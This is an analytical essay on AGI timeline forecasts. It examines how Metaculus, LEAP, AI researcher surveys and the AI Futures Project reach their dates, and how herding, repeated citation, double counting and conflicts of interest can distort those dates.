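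Forecasts can come to share a source, as happened in November 2026. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates sharply earlier and named the METR report as the biggest reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, covered this change and similar ones by Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Metaculus users added Lifland's post to the key factors on the general question.

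These four reasons to expect AGI soon rest largely on one METR report. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, many people will have been wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz was unimpressed for a different reason, and asked whether people really needed METR in order to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace for months.

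### Seeing the answer before giving one

Forecasters on Metaculus also share a source on the page itself, the Community Prediction. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 might open Barnett's question and see a median of 2030. They may reasonably think that 1,900 people know something they don't, and enter 2037 or 2038. This probably improves their own forecast, but the crowd now gets only half of what they knew, because the rest of their answer repeats earlier forecasts.

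If all newcomers believe 2045 but forecast a date halfway between that and the current headline date, the headline date will approach 2045 slowly with each wave of newcomers. It moves to about 2037 once the first wave's forecasts carry most of the weight, then to 2041 after the next wave. If newcomers copy the headline date outright, it never moves. So copying mostly makes a crowd slow to change. The slow response of the Metaculus dates in the spring of 2026 fits this, but the dates would also have moved slowly if most forecasters hadn't logged in.

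Experiments have produced mixed results on how much social influence harms group estimates. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich answer factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times each. Only some students saw the others' answers between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become meaningfully more accurate. This result is worrying for Metaculus because a narrower range of forecasts looks like better knowledge.

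Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in 2017 with 1,360 people online. When everyone had equal influence, groups became more accurate after seeing one another's estimates, because the people who were furthest off changed their answers the most. When one person was at the centre of the network and everyone else could see their estimate, the group moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate. Metaculus has no single central forecaster, though an influential blogger can come close to being one.

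The closest comparison to Metaculus comes from a 2020 study by Zhi Da and Xing Huang of Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. They randomly varied how much of other people's forecasts each user could see. Users who saw more made better individual forecasts, but the average forecast was worse because people left out what only they knew. Estimize changed its design so that users had to forecast before seeing the consensus. Companies report earnings every quarter, so Estimize could check that this worked. Nobody can check it for AGI dates, but seeing other people's forecasts should still lead users to leave out what only they know.

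Metaculus offers a weaker version of this protection by hiding the Community Prediction when a question first opens. Barnett's question has a "spot scoring time" two days after it opened, which is normally when the Community Prediction appears. That delay is sensible for a question that lasts a month, but this one may last 179 years, so nearly everyone who ever forecasts on it will have been able to see the median first. Users can also choose to hide the number in their settings, but people who follow AI closely have probably already seen the date elsewhere. Asking for a first forecast before showing the median, as Estimize did, would take users a few seconds and record what they thought before they looked.

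Sharing information can make a crowd more accurate even if it also makes the forecasters' errors more correlated. A large crowd's error depends on ρσ², where ρ is the correlation and σ is the typical individual error, and good shared information can reduce σ by enough to outweigh the rise in ρ. Suppose forecasters start with a typical error of 10 years and a correlation of 0.1, so that a large crowd is typically off by 3.2 years. If they all read the same excellent report, and their typical error falls to 5 years while the correlation rises to 0.3, the crowd is typically off by only 2.7 years. The Good Judgment Project found something similar, as forecasters who argued in teams did better than those who worked alone.

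This is a good defence of reading METR's reports and arguing in the comments. It is a weaker defence of the displayed median, which gives forecasters a date, April 2030, without the reasoning they would need to check for mistakes.

### What other groups answered

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) differs from Metaculus in that the institute picks the members. The panel's experts include computer science professors, people in the AI industry and economists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

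LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as the human. A footnote on the same page summarises this as beating "top human performance", which is stricter. The panel forecast whether, and when, more than half of its own members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050, with a middle half from 2039 to 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

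People who quote "2050" tend to leave out the condition "if it does". For a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the median and the 75% point, or about 2057. The Metaculus date needs almost no such correction, since in early 2025 its forecasters put only 1.7% on dates after 2199.

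Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can also distinguish forecasters changing their minds from new forecasters joining, which Metaculus can't easily do. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases are modest, but new participants can't explain them. Over roughly the same months, the Metaculus date for general AI barely moved.

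Large surveys of AI researchers come out less often. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others, chosen at random, the same question about every occupation, and their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and the survey is now three years old, a long time in AI.

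Manifold has a copy of Barnett's question. In April 2026, Manifold showed 2036 for it, apparently from 23 traders.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Their simplest model starts from how much AI already speeds up programmers. For Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the speed-up was 2 times, the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and an Automated Coder would need a speed-up of 20 times. So:

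months to wait = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21

That gives May 2028, or June 2029 if the doubling time is eight months instead of five. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland combined this with other methods and their own judgment, and their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, respectively.

These dates had been moving earlier all year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues then took the METR report to mean that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%. All the authors now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also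 gave a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, would exist before 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, backed away from an earlier endorsement of METR's findings, partly because extra computing power for experiments had probably driven some of the speed-up. Tadepalli also objected to using the report as evidence for the step from AI research to all white-collar work, because it covers only how fast AI is taking over AI research. People with later dates mostly doubt that an AI that is superb at AI research would soon become superb at everything, since that may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's evidence doesn't address that doubt. This objection seems right, and it applies to the Metaculus date too, because the model car task in Barnett's question is very different from AI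 research.

| Respondents | Date asked | What has to exist | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, about 1,800 | July–October 2026 | Weak AGI: short list of tests, including a video game | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users, about 1,800 (Longterm Wiki) | March 2026 | General AI: two-hour Turing test, model car, exams, coding | September 2032 |
| Metaculus users, about 1,900 | November–December 2026 | The same | April 2030 |
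| Manifold traders, apparently 23 | April 2026 | The same, with the older exam rule | 2036 (an average) |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
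| AI researchers, separate random group | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |
| Kokotajlo, Halstead, Lifland (Lifland and colleagues) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project authors (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| The same | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

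The AI Futures Project also assumes in its dates that nobody deliberately slows AI down, while the Metaculus dates include the chance of a pause, a war over Taiwan and anything else that might delay AGI.

### Definitions or people

Definitions clearly matter, but they may not explain the whole spread. As Mowshowitz says, people talking about timelines may mean anything from a particular ability to the point after which humans can no longer change the outcome. In the summer and autumn of 2026, much the same Metaculus crowd gave dates three years apart for weak and general AI. The AI researchers' dates differed by 69 years depending on whether the question used "task" or "occupation". That gap probably has more to do with how little thought respondents gave the questions than with automation.

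To see how forecasts depend on who answers, we need to ask different people the same question. LEAP did this within its panel, and its experts and superforecasters were only three years apart on AGI. The three AI Futures Project authors, who share a model and many of the same arguments, were 26 months apart on the Automated Coder.

Manifold's copy of Barnett's question gives 2036, more than three years later than the Metaculus date at the time. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because Manifold shows an average and Metaculus shows a median, which is earlier whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Fitting a smooth skewed curve (a lognormal) to the Metaculus quartiles from June 2026, and counting everything after 2100 as 2100, where Manifold's scale seems to end, gives a Metaculus average of about 2039. The Manifold traders' average was therefore probably a few years earlier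 than the Metaculus crowd's, but with only 23 traders, I wouldn't put weight on the difference in either direction.

These comparisons are all between similar groups, which may be why it seems to matter so little who makes the forecasts. Metaculus and LEAP differ much more. In spring 2026 their dates were about 17 years apart, 2033 for Metaculus and 2050 for LEAP, and the gap is larger without LEAP's condition. LEAP's definition is broader than Barnett's, although it doesn't require a robot. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* likewise finds the Metaculus definition too strict about robots and too lax about long projects and new scientific insights.

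One rough way to estimate how much of the gap comes from the definitions is to find a forecaster with early dates who has forecast something at least as demanding as LEAP's AGI. In January 2026, before the METR report, Lifland had a median of 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. That is two years later than the Metaculus date, for a harder definition. The LEAP experts' date is 15 years later than his, even though their definition is slightly easier. By this comparison, nearly all of the gap comes from who is answering. But this relies on one forecaster, and another comparison could give a different split, because people who expect slow progress may also expect a much longer wait between AI passing Barnett's tests and AI doing every desk job. The 2022 tournament also suggests that who is answering matters, since its superforecasters gave a date decades later than Metaculus users did for a similar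 list of tasks.

The groups with early dates aren't independent of each other. When Metaculus and the AI Futures Project agree, that is partly because some of the same people have been talking to each other for years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's views back to his 2018 Metaculus forecast, which gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Lifland once ranked tenth on Metaculus's volume-weighted ranking.

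The later dates may still be wrong. LEAP's experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the superforecasters said 2028. While the survey was still open, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes, less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. If the length doubles every four months, as METR had found, AI will reach eight hours in about October 2026. For that to take until 2030, the doubling time would have to increase to around three years. Some slowdown is possible, and long tasks are hard to measure, but the 2030 forecast looks like the same mistake that Todd found in most forecasts of the past 18 months. This gives some reason to think that the experts' 2050 date is also too late, though underestimating progress in software doesn't prove that they underestimated it in every other profession.

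A single survey could settle much of this by putting Barnett's question and LEAP's definition to several groups, including a sample of Metaculus users. Nobody seems to have run one, though *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put questions about the American economy to economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public.

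## How the AGI dates became cited evidence

Metaculus' dates for AGI appear in news stories, charts, campaign pages and policy reports, and far more people have probably read one of the dates than have read the question behind it. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, an account of its methods written after a decade of forecasting, lists the AGI question as one of the site's most cited and shows news articles that quoted it.

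The same account cites impressive results as reasons to trust the site. In a large yearly forecasting contest, the Community Prediction ranked in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. It also did better than real-money markets and the election site FiveThirtyEight on the 2022 US midterms. But those events were at most about a year away, so a journalist who cites this record to support the AGI date is relying on a very different kind of forecast.

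### A headline and a campaign page

In spring 2023, The Decoder ran the headline "Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026". The date came from the weak AGI question, which then had a median of January 2026. The article explained that there were two questions and gave both dates, along with some earlier forecasts. But it described the requirements much more broadly than the criteria do.

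| The Decoder's wording | What the question required |
|---|---|
| "human-like AI" | One system that passes four tests |
| "all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform" | Four tasks that the question's author thought a typical graduate would find easy |
| "assemble a car" | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari |
| "pass challenging intelligence tests" | Probably the programming problems, which are of medium difficulty |

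The change to the graduate's tasks matters most. An AI that could do everything a graduate finds easy could plan a holiday, look after a toddler for an afternoon and notice that a friend was upset, but the weak question doesn't require any of these abilities.

The article also left out the middle half, which would have shown how unsure the forecasters were. January 2026 passed and the question stayed open, so anyone who remembers only the headline will think Metaculus made a firm prediction and got it wrong.

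PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, also uses the weak question. Its *Timelines to AGI* reports "a 50% chance of a weak AGI being publicly known by 2027", without the criteria, the range or the date of the reading. The year is also ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. If each 25% of the probability in Metaculus's July–October 2026 reading was spread evenly over its dates, forecasters gave weak AGI a 32% chance of arriving by the first day of 2027 and a 54% chance by the last day.

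Forecasts can be cited carefully in little space. For example, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* uses medians from Metaculus and Manifold, gives the date of its last update (June 26, 2026) and warns readers not to treat the specific months or years as definitive.

### How volunteers became experts

In February 2023, Our World in Data published a chart of AI timelines and asked in its title what "experts in artificial intelligence" expect. Aldred (2023) shared the chart and its description of the data on the EA Forum in *AI timelines*. The chart covered 1,128 people: 812 individual AI experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a detailed study of when AI might transform the economy.

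Of these "experts", 28% were Metaculus users, and anyone can join Metaculus. The chart used only the combined forecast of these 315 users, not their separate opinions. The World Economic Forum then republished the article as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023). Its summary described the chart as showing "the responses of experts" and mentioned disagreement among "those working in the field". Some of the 315 may well have worked in AI, but nobody had checked.

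Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts for 80,000 Hours is more careful. Its text dates the reading to February 2026 and gives two points on the curve, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It also warns that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI. But a caption on the same page says the "mean estimate" fell from 50 years to five. The figure is a median, and by February 2026 it was about seven years away. The difference matters because the mean of the June 2026 forecast was roughly six years later than its median.

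The review's table also states that the superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the "same definition" of AGI as Metaculus. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's criteria were weaker than those of Metaculus's general AI question. The superforecasters gave a much later date than the Metaculus forecasters for easier tasks, so the two groups disagreed by more than the table suggests.

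Sites that copy a Metaculus forecast can keep showing it long after it has changed. In April 2026, a Longterm Wiki page said in the present tense that Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, figures from around the start of 2025. The wiki had stored a copy of the question in February 2026, when the median was April 2033. By late 2026 the median had moved back to 2030, so the uncorrected page was roughly right again.

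Longterm Wiki also describes the general AI question as a "prediction market question". This common mistake makes the forecast sound as if people had bet money on it.

The legal website Lawfare handled the problem of old forecasts well. It released the podcast episode *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (Frazier and Turan, 2026) on May 12, and noted on the episode's page that it was recorded on April 23 and that the forecasts have probably changed since then.

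### Reviews for researchers and policymakers

A January 2023 review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sorted forecasts by method. "Inside-view" models estimate what it would take to build advanced AI, for example by comparing machines' computing power with the brain's. The best known, by Cotra, had a median of 2052. "Outside-view" models ignore most such details and are based on how long comparable research efforts have taken. One of them had a median after 2100. Forecasts based on people's judgment, such as those from Metaculus and Samotsvety (whose median was 2043), tended to agree with the inside-view models or give earlier dates.

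Experienced forecasters came to conclusions similar to those of the inside-view models, but they had probably read about those models first. Their agreement may therefore not be independent evidence that the models are right.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written mainly for American policymakers, gives the fullest treatment of the Metaculus dates in a policy report. It says the site's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and cautions that the site's criteria "set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI". RAND attributes this to a forecasting site's need for checkable criteria, which narrow the target and make it easier to reach. This is true of the exams and the programming problems, but less true of the model Ferrari, which makes the question harder for an AI that could already do any office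 job.

RAND's summary is less reliable than the chapter. According to a footnote, estimates for "weak" and "strong" AGI on Metaculus "shifted from 50 years to five years from 2025". These numbers fit only the general question, which had a median 50 years away in 2020 and five years away in early 2025. The weak question's median was 2050 in early 2020, only 30 years away, and 2026 by early 2025. The wording also suggests that the 50 years started in 2025. A policymaker who read only the summary would take 2030 as the Metaculus date, while the chapter gives 2033. The dates differ because the two passages rely on readings of the forecast about a year apart.

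Language models drafted most of RAND's text. The researchers say they corrected invented citations, outdated facts and confused concepts, and this footnote may be an error they missed. A person may have introduced it instead, since RAND cites the 80,000 Hours review, which has a caption with the same drop "from 50 years to five years".

Metaculus has also begun to give policymakers economic forecasts directly, through its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub. In the Lawfare episode, Frazier and Turan discussed the hub's forecast that total employment could fall by 2035, which differs strikingly from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. These forecasts are easier to use than an AGI date because a labour ministry can plan for, say, a 5% fall in employment without deciding what counts as general intelligence, and official statistics will show whether the forecast was right.

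### Do the forecasts change decisions?

In early 2025, Filan asked Aguirre how useful Metaculus had been to FLI, and Aguirre answered "surprisingly little". He said most of the value came from turning a vague worry into a precise question. The forecasts rarely surprised him. If he thought something was 90% likely, the Metaculus forecast was almost never 10%. Founders usually exaggerate the importance of what they have built, so his answer is fairly credible.

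Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus gave a much higher chance of war than most people did, and Aguirre believed that a few people had left the country because of its forecast. *Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), credits the site with helping American state governments respond to COVID-19. But FAS was about to run a tournament with Metaculus, so its praise is weaker evidence than an official's account of a decision that the forecasts changed.

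His other exception was the AGI date, which he thought influenced AI safety work because people in AI trust the site's track record and its forecasters' knowledge of the subject. He didn't name any project that someone had started or dropped because of the date.

This is somewhat at odds with his verdict on FLI, itself a major funder of AI safety work. If the date matters so much to the field, one would expect it to have mattered at FLI. The most likely explanation is that FLI's leaders already expected AGI fairly soon, so they learned nothing new from a forecast of 2030. It would have been more useful to someone who had assumed AGI was 50 years away.

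*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives less weight to small differences between dates, calling the choice between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". It matches policies to broad periods. If AGI is coming in the late 2020s or early 2030s, it recommends urgent spending on safety. If AGI is coming between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, governments can build up their capacity steadily and watch for signs of change. The general question's median moved from 2030 to 2033 and back, staying within the first period. A government following this scheme would have had no reason to change course, though a researcher choosing between a two-year project and a six-year one might have.

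RAND also has an explanation for why officials seldom use forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help them much unless they also know whether a policy would change that chance. Aguirre said something similar in July 2025 on Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast hosted by Spencer Greenberg. He said prediction does "a surprisingly small part of the job" of making a decision. People also need help working out their goals and options, and Metaculus was thinking about how to provide it. They often need many very specific forecasts quickly, too. He expected AI systems to supply those and at some point replace what Metaculus currently does.

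In that interview he described the site as "a little bit of a Wikipedia of the future", a place to find the generally accepted view. He admitted that nobody knows how accurate its AI forecasts will be, but thought people wouldn't find more accurate ones elsewhere. The second claim is doubtful, because a site that reports the accepted view will do badly whenever that view is wrong, and the unconventional *AI 2027* scenario did so well in Todd's comparison.

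### Counting one forecast twice

A Metaculus user might read a policy report that cites Metaculus before making a forecast. If the forecast then agrees with the report, this is partly because the report drew on Metaculus's own number. An early reader of Epoch AI's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* saw this problem. In a comment on the EA Forum copy, the reader wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were, and assumed that the Metaculus estimate already took the others into account.

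Treating copies as independent evidence can make a reader much too confident. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AGI will arrive before 2035 or after, and then finds three sources pointing to an early date, each of which should double the odds if it is independent:

three independent sources: odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%

one source and two copies of it: odds of 2 to 1, or 67%

A table in RAND's report rates the general shift towards earlier AGI dates as a highly robust signal. According to a note, the ratings take account of each signal's "consistency and independence". The evidence is AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, the Metaculus forecasts and the 80,000 Hours review, but that review is largely a summary of other people's forecasts, including the other two sources.

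RAND also cites what it calls an "independent European policy assessment", which RAND also published. That assessment, based on "the same evidence", found that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. A second assessment of the same evidence can confirm that the first group reasoned sensibly, but it can't add much to the evidence.

Removing the duplicates doesn't change RAND's conclusion that forecasts are moving earlier, because AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. RAND also rated specific dates as a weak signal. The double counting is a bigger problem for readers who see 2033 in three places and conclude that three groups reached it independently.

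How the reports affect the forecasts depends on what people take from them. If people only copy the published date into their own forecasts, the median changes more slowly, as it does when newcomers copy the median on the question page. This effect can't have been very strong in 2025, when the general question's median moved more than three years later in eight months while explainers were still quoting 2030 or 2031.

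The loop is more dangerous if people treat a change in the date as evidence in its own right. Suppose good news about AI justifies moving the date s years earlier, reports then announce that timelines are shrinking, and forecasters respond to each move by adding a further fraction b of it. Then:

total move = s + bs + b²s + … = s / (1 − b)

If the news justifies a two-year move and b is 0.3, the date ends up moving by 2.9 years. The same happens in the other direction when the news is disappointing. This could have contributed to the large swings in the Metaculus dates, but nobody seems to have estimated b. A first step would be to count how many forecasters commenting on the AGI questions give other people's timelines, rather than facts about AI, as their reason for moving.

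RAND discusses a wider feedback loop, in which forecasts affect what they predict. Moore's Law, for example, started as an observation about how fast chips were improving and became a target that companies planned around. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon could likewise attract investment and bring AGI sooner, or it could alarm governments into slowing its development. RAND doesn't try to work out which effect is larger, and there is little evidence either way.

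### A founder with a cause

The other objection is that Aguirre is involved with FLI but has kept a role at Metaculus, where a founder has led the board. FLI wants governments to license the most powerful AI systems, pause AGI development, and forbid superintelligence until there are very strong guarantees that it is safe. These measures seem more urgent if AGI is four years away than if it is 40. RAND recommends that forecasting institutions "be independent of the organizations whose futures they are predicting". It was referring to AI companies, but the same reasoning applies to an organisation trying to stop them.

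Aguirre can't simply enter a date, but he could still influence what the public hears, most easily through the wording of the questions. Easier tests lead to earlier dates, and a campaigner can quote the weak question's date without saying anything false. Aguirre also has a vote in any dispute over how that question should resolve.

He could also influence who makes forecasts. Because the newest forecasts carry so much weight, a link in a popular FLI newsletter could bring the date forward for a while, even if everyone who followed it answered honestly. But an AI company with enthusiastic employees could do the same, and a sceptical blogger could make the date later.

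Metaculus's scoring hardly deters dishonest forecasts on the AGI questions, because so few points are at stake. The site's code is public, so a programmer can check whether the formula for combining forecasts is rigged, but not whether the forecasters are biased. The most useful safeguard is probably that the criteria, the headline forecast and its history are public. Outsiders such as New Savanna's author have kept their own records of the dates, and Manifold's copy of the general question allows a rough comparison with a site that Aguirre didn't found.

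Nobody seems to have shown that Aguirre or anyone else at Metaculus has biased the AGI dates, and the limited evidence suggests they haven't. The general question's date moved years further into the future during 2025, while FLI was calling for a pause. Aguirre didn't push to close the weak question early. The site's forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, whereas a campaign to alarm people would produce overestimates.

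None of this is a proper test, but Metaculus could run one by comparing the forecasts of users who arrived through FLI with everyone else's, or by hiding the current median from a random group of new forecasters and asking them for a date. *Less Noise, More Truth* ends by advertising the company's services to businesses, which pay for forecasts they can trust, so Metaculus also has a commercial reason to run the test. In the meantime, it could state Aguirre's position at FLI beside the AGI dates, much as a medical journal prints its authors' financial interests beside their results.

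## Whether a crowd's probability is evidence about an event without precedent

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues in detail that forecasters can be honest and free of conflicts of interest and still be guessing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, were writing about governments' use of estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They didn't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise and thought private decision makers might find them helpful. But they argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons beyond a bare number. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask to see the evidence.

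### Three ways to support a number

Most risk estimates come from counting cases in a set of similar past events, called a reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among comparable drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. Politics is harder, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which would have been a first, could be compared with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties.

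Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI is too unlike anything in the past for us to estimate its probability from past events. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers fitting a trend to the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would cover only the technology we have now.

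A forecaster can also work from a theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI forecasters have no theory this good. Some assume that a machine will need about as much computation as a human brain, then guess how much a brain uses. The result doesn't measure the risk of losing control of the machine.

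That leaves personal judgment. In the 2022 XPT forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12% after months of debate. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

These arguments are weaker against AGI dates. Earlier research efforts provide a loose reference class, and trends in computing power provide something like a theory. But the two approaches have produced medians about 50 years apart, so a forecaster still has to use judgment to choose between them.

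### How many rare events it takes

When people can't check a judgment, they often trust it because the person making it has been right before. With rare events, it takes a very long record to show who is right.

Suppose Ana and Ben answer the same list of unrelated questions about unlikely events. Ana says 1% every time and Ben says 3%. Under the log score, Ana's lead over Ben changes after each question by:

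if the event doesn't happen: ln(0.99 / 0.97) = +0.020

if the event happens: ln(0.01 / 0.03) = −1.099

One event therefore costs Ana the lead she has built up over 54 uneventful questions. She stays ahead as long as fewer than 1.8% of the events happen. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the wrong person is ahead:

| Resolved questions | Events needed to put Ben ahead | Chance Ben leads if 1% is right | Chance Ana leads if 3% is right |
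|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 300 | 6 | 8% | 11% |
| 600 | 11 | 4% | 3% |

If one forecaster gives rare events a 1% chance and another gives them 3%, it takes about 600 questions to be 95% sure of picking the better forecaster. At 0.1% and 0.3%, it takes about 6,000. By May 2023, Metaculus had resolved 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, and most of those weren't about rare events. The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts were further apart, with median estimates of extinction risk of 0.38% and 3%. It would still take about 260 rare-event questions to tell which estimate was better, and the tournament had only 172 questions of all kinds.

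Narayanan and Kapoor give much larger numbers. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that showing the first to be better would take around a hundred million questions with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. But they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores comes from luck. If both answered the same questions, as people on Metaculus can, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and around 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. That is still more than ten times the number Metaculus has ever resolved, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds.

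An undetected error of this kind could matter a lot. A 1% chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. A government that took the first figure literally might consider drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that the log score pushes estimates up because it penalizes underestimates so heavily. Suppose someone thinks the risk is probably 0.01% but sees a one in ten chance that it is really 10%. Their expected score is highest if they say about 1%, which is the correct weighted average (0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%). On Metaculus, the bigger distortion would be downward, since forecasters who underestimated the risk of extinction would not be around to lose points if it happened.

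### A forecaster's own doubts

Nuño Sempere, himself a member of the Samotsvety forecasting team, worries in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that forecasters can learn the wrong lesson from experience. He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. There is a 55% chance that 30 years will pass without one, and during those years a person who says 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. Forecasters who learned during a period of slow technological change may likewise have got used to predicting very little of it.

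Sempere also thinks forecasters may not have considered what will actually happen. In theory, a rational person starts with a list of possibilities and shifts probability among them as evidence comes in, but this only works if the truth is on the list. He suspects that with AI it often isn't. He points out that hardly anyone foresaw the rise of large language models, and that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had studied the dangers of advanced AI for years, did not. Adding more forecasters to Metaculus won't help if none of them has thought of the right possibility.

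Sempere's other complaints are more practical. His colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. Writing a precise definition takes a lot of work, but without one people can answer different questions without noticing. Sempere would prefer to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index. Most forecasters are also unpaid or badly paid, so they do little research on each question and tend to leave as their careers improve.

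Sempere saw little connection between the questions and anyone's decisions. One question in Metaculus' AI Progress Tournament, for example, was how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. A funder might learn more from asking whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, though Sempere grants that this would be harder to settle.

He concludes that forecasting "does OK" compared with the alternatives, such as books, think-tank reports and deferring to famous intellectuals. He suggests what he calls a Faustian bargain, which is to give more weight on long-term questions to people who have done well on short-term ones, knowing that the skill may not transfer. In the XPT, weighting people this way would have made little difference.

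### Is AGI the right thing to forecast?

In a May 2025 essay, summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI isn't a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads over the long term, not on a sudden breakthrough. OpenAI had just released o3, and people were arguing about whether it counted as AGI. They opened by asking why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when somebody had built it (reprinted in Machine Learning Times' *AGI is not a milestone*, 2025). Metaculus' weak AGI question provides for a committee to decide whether the event has happened, which wasn't necessary for the first atomic bomb.

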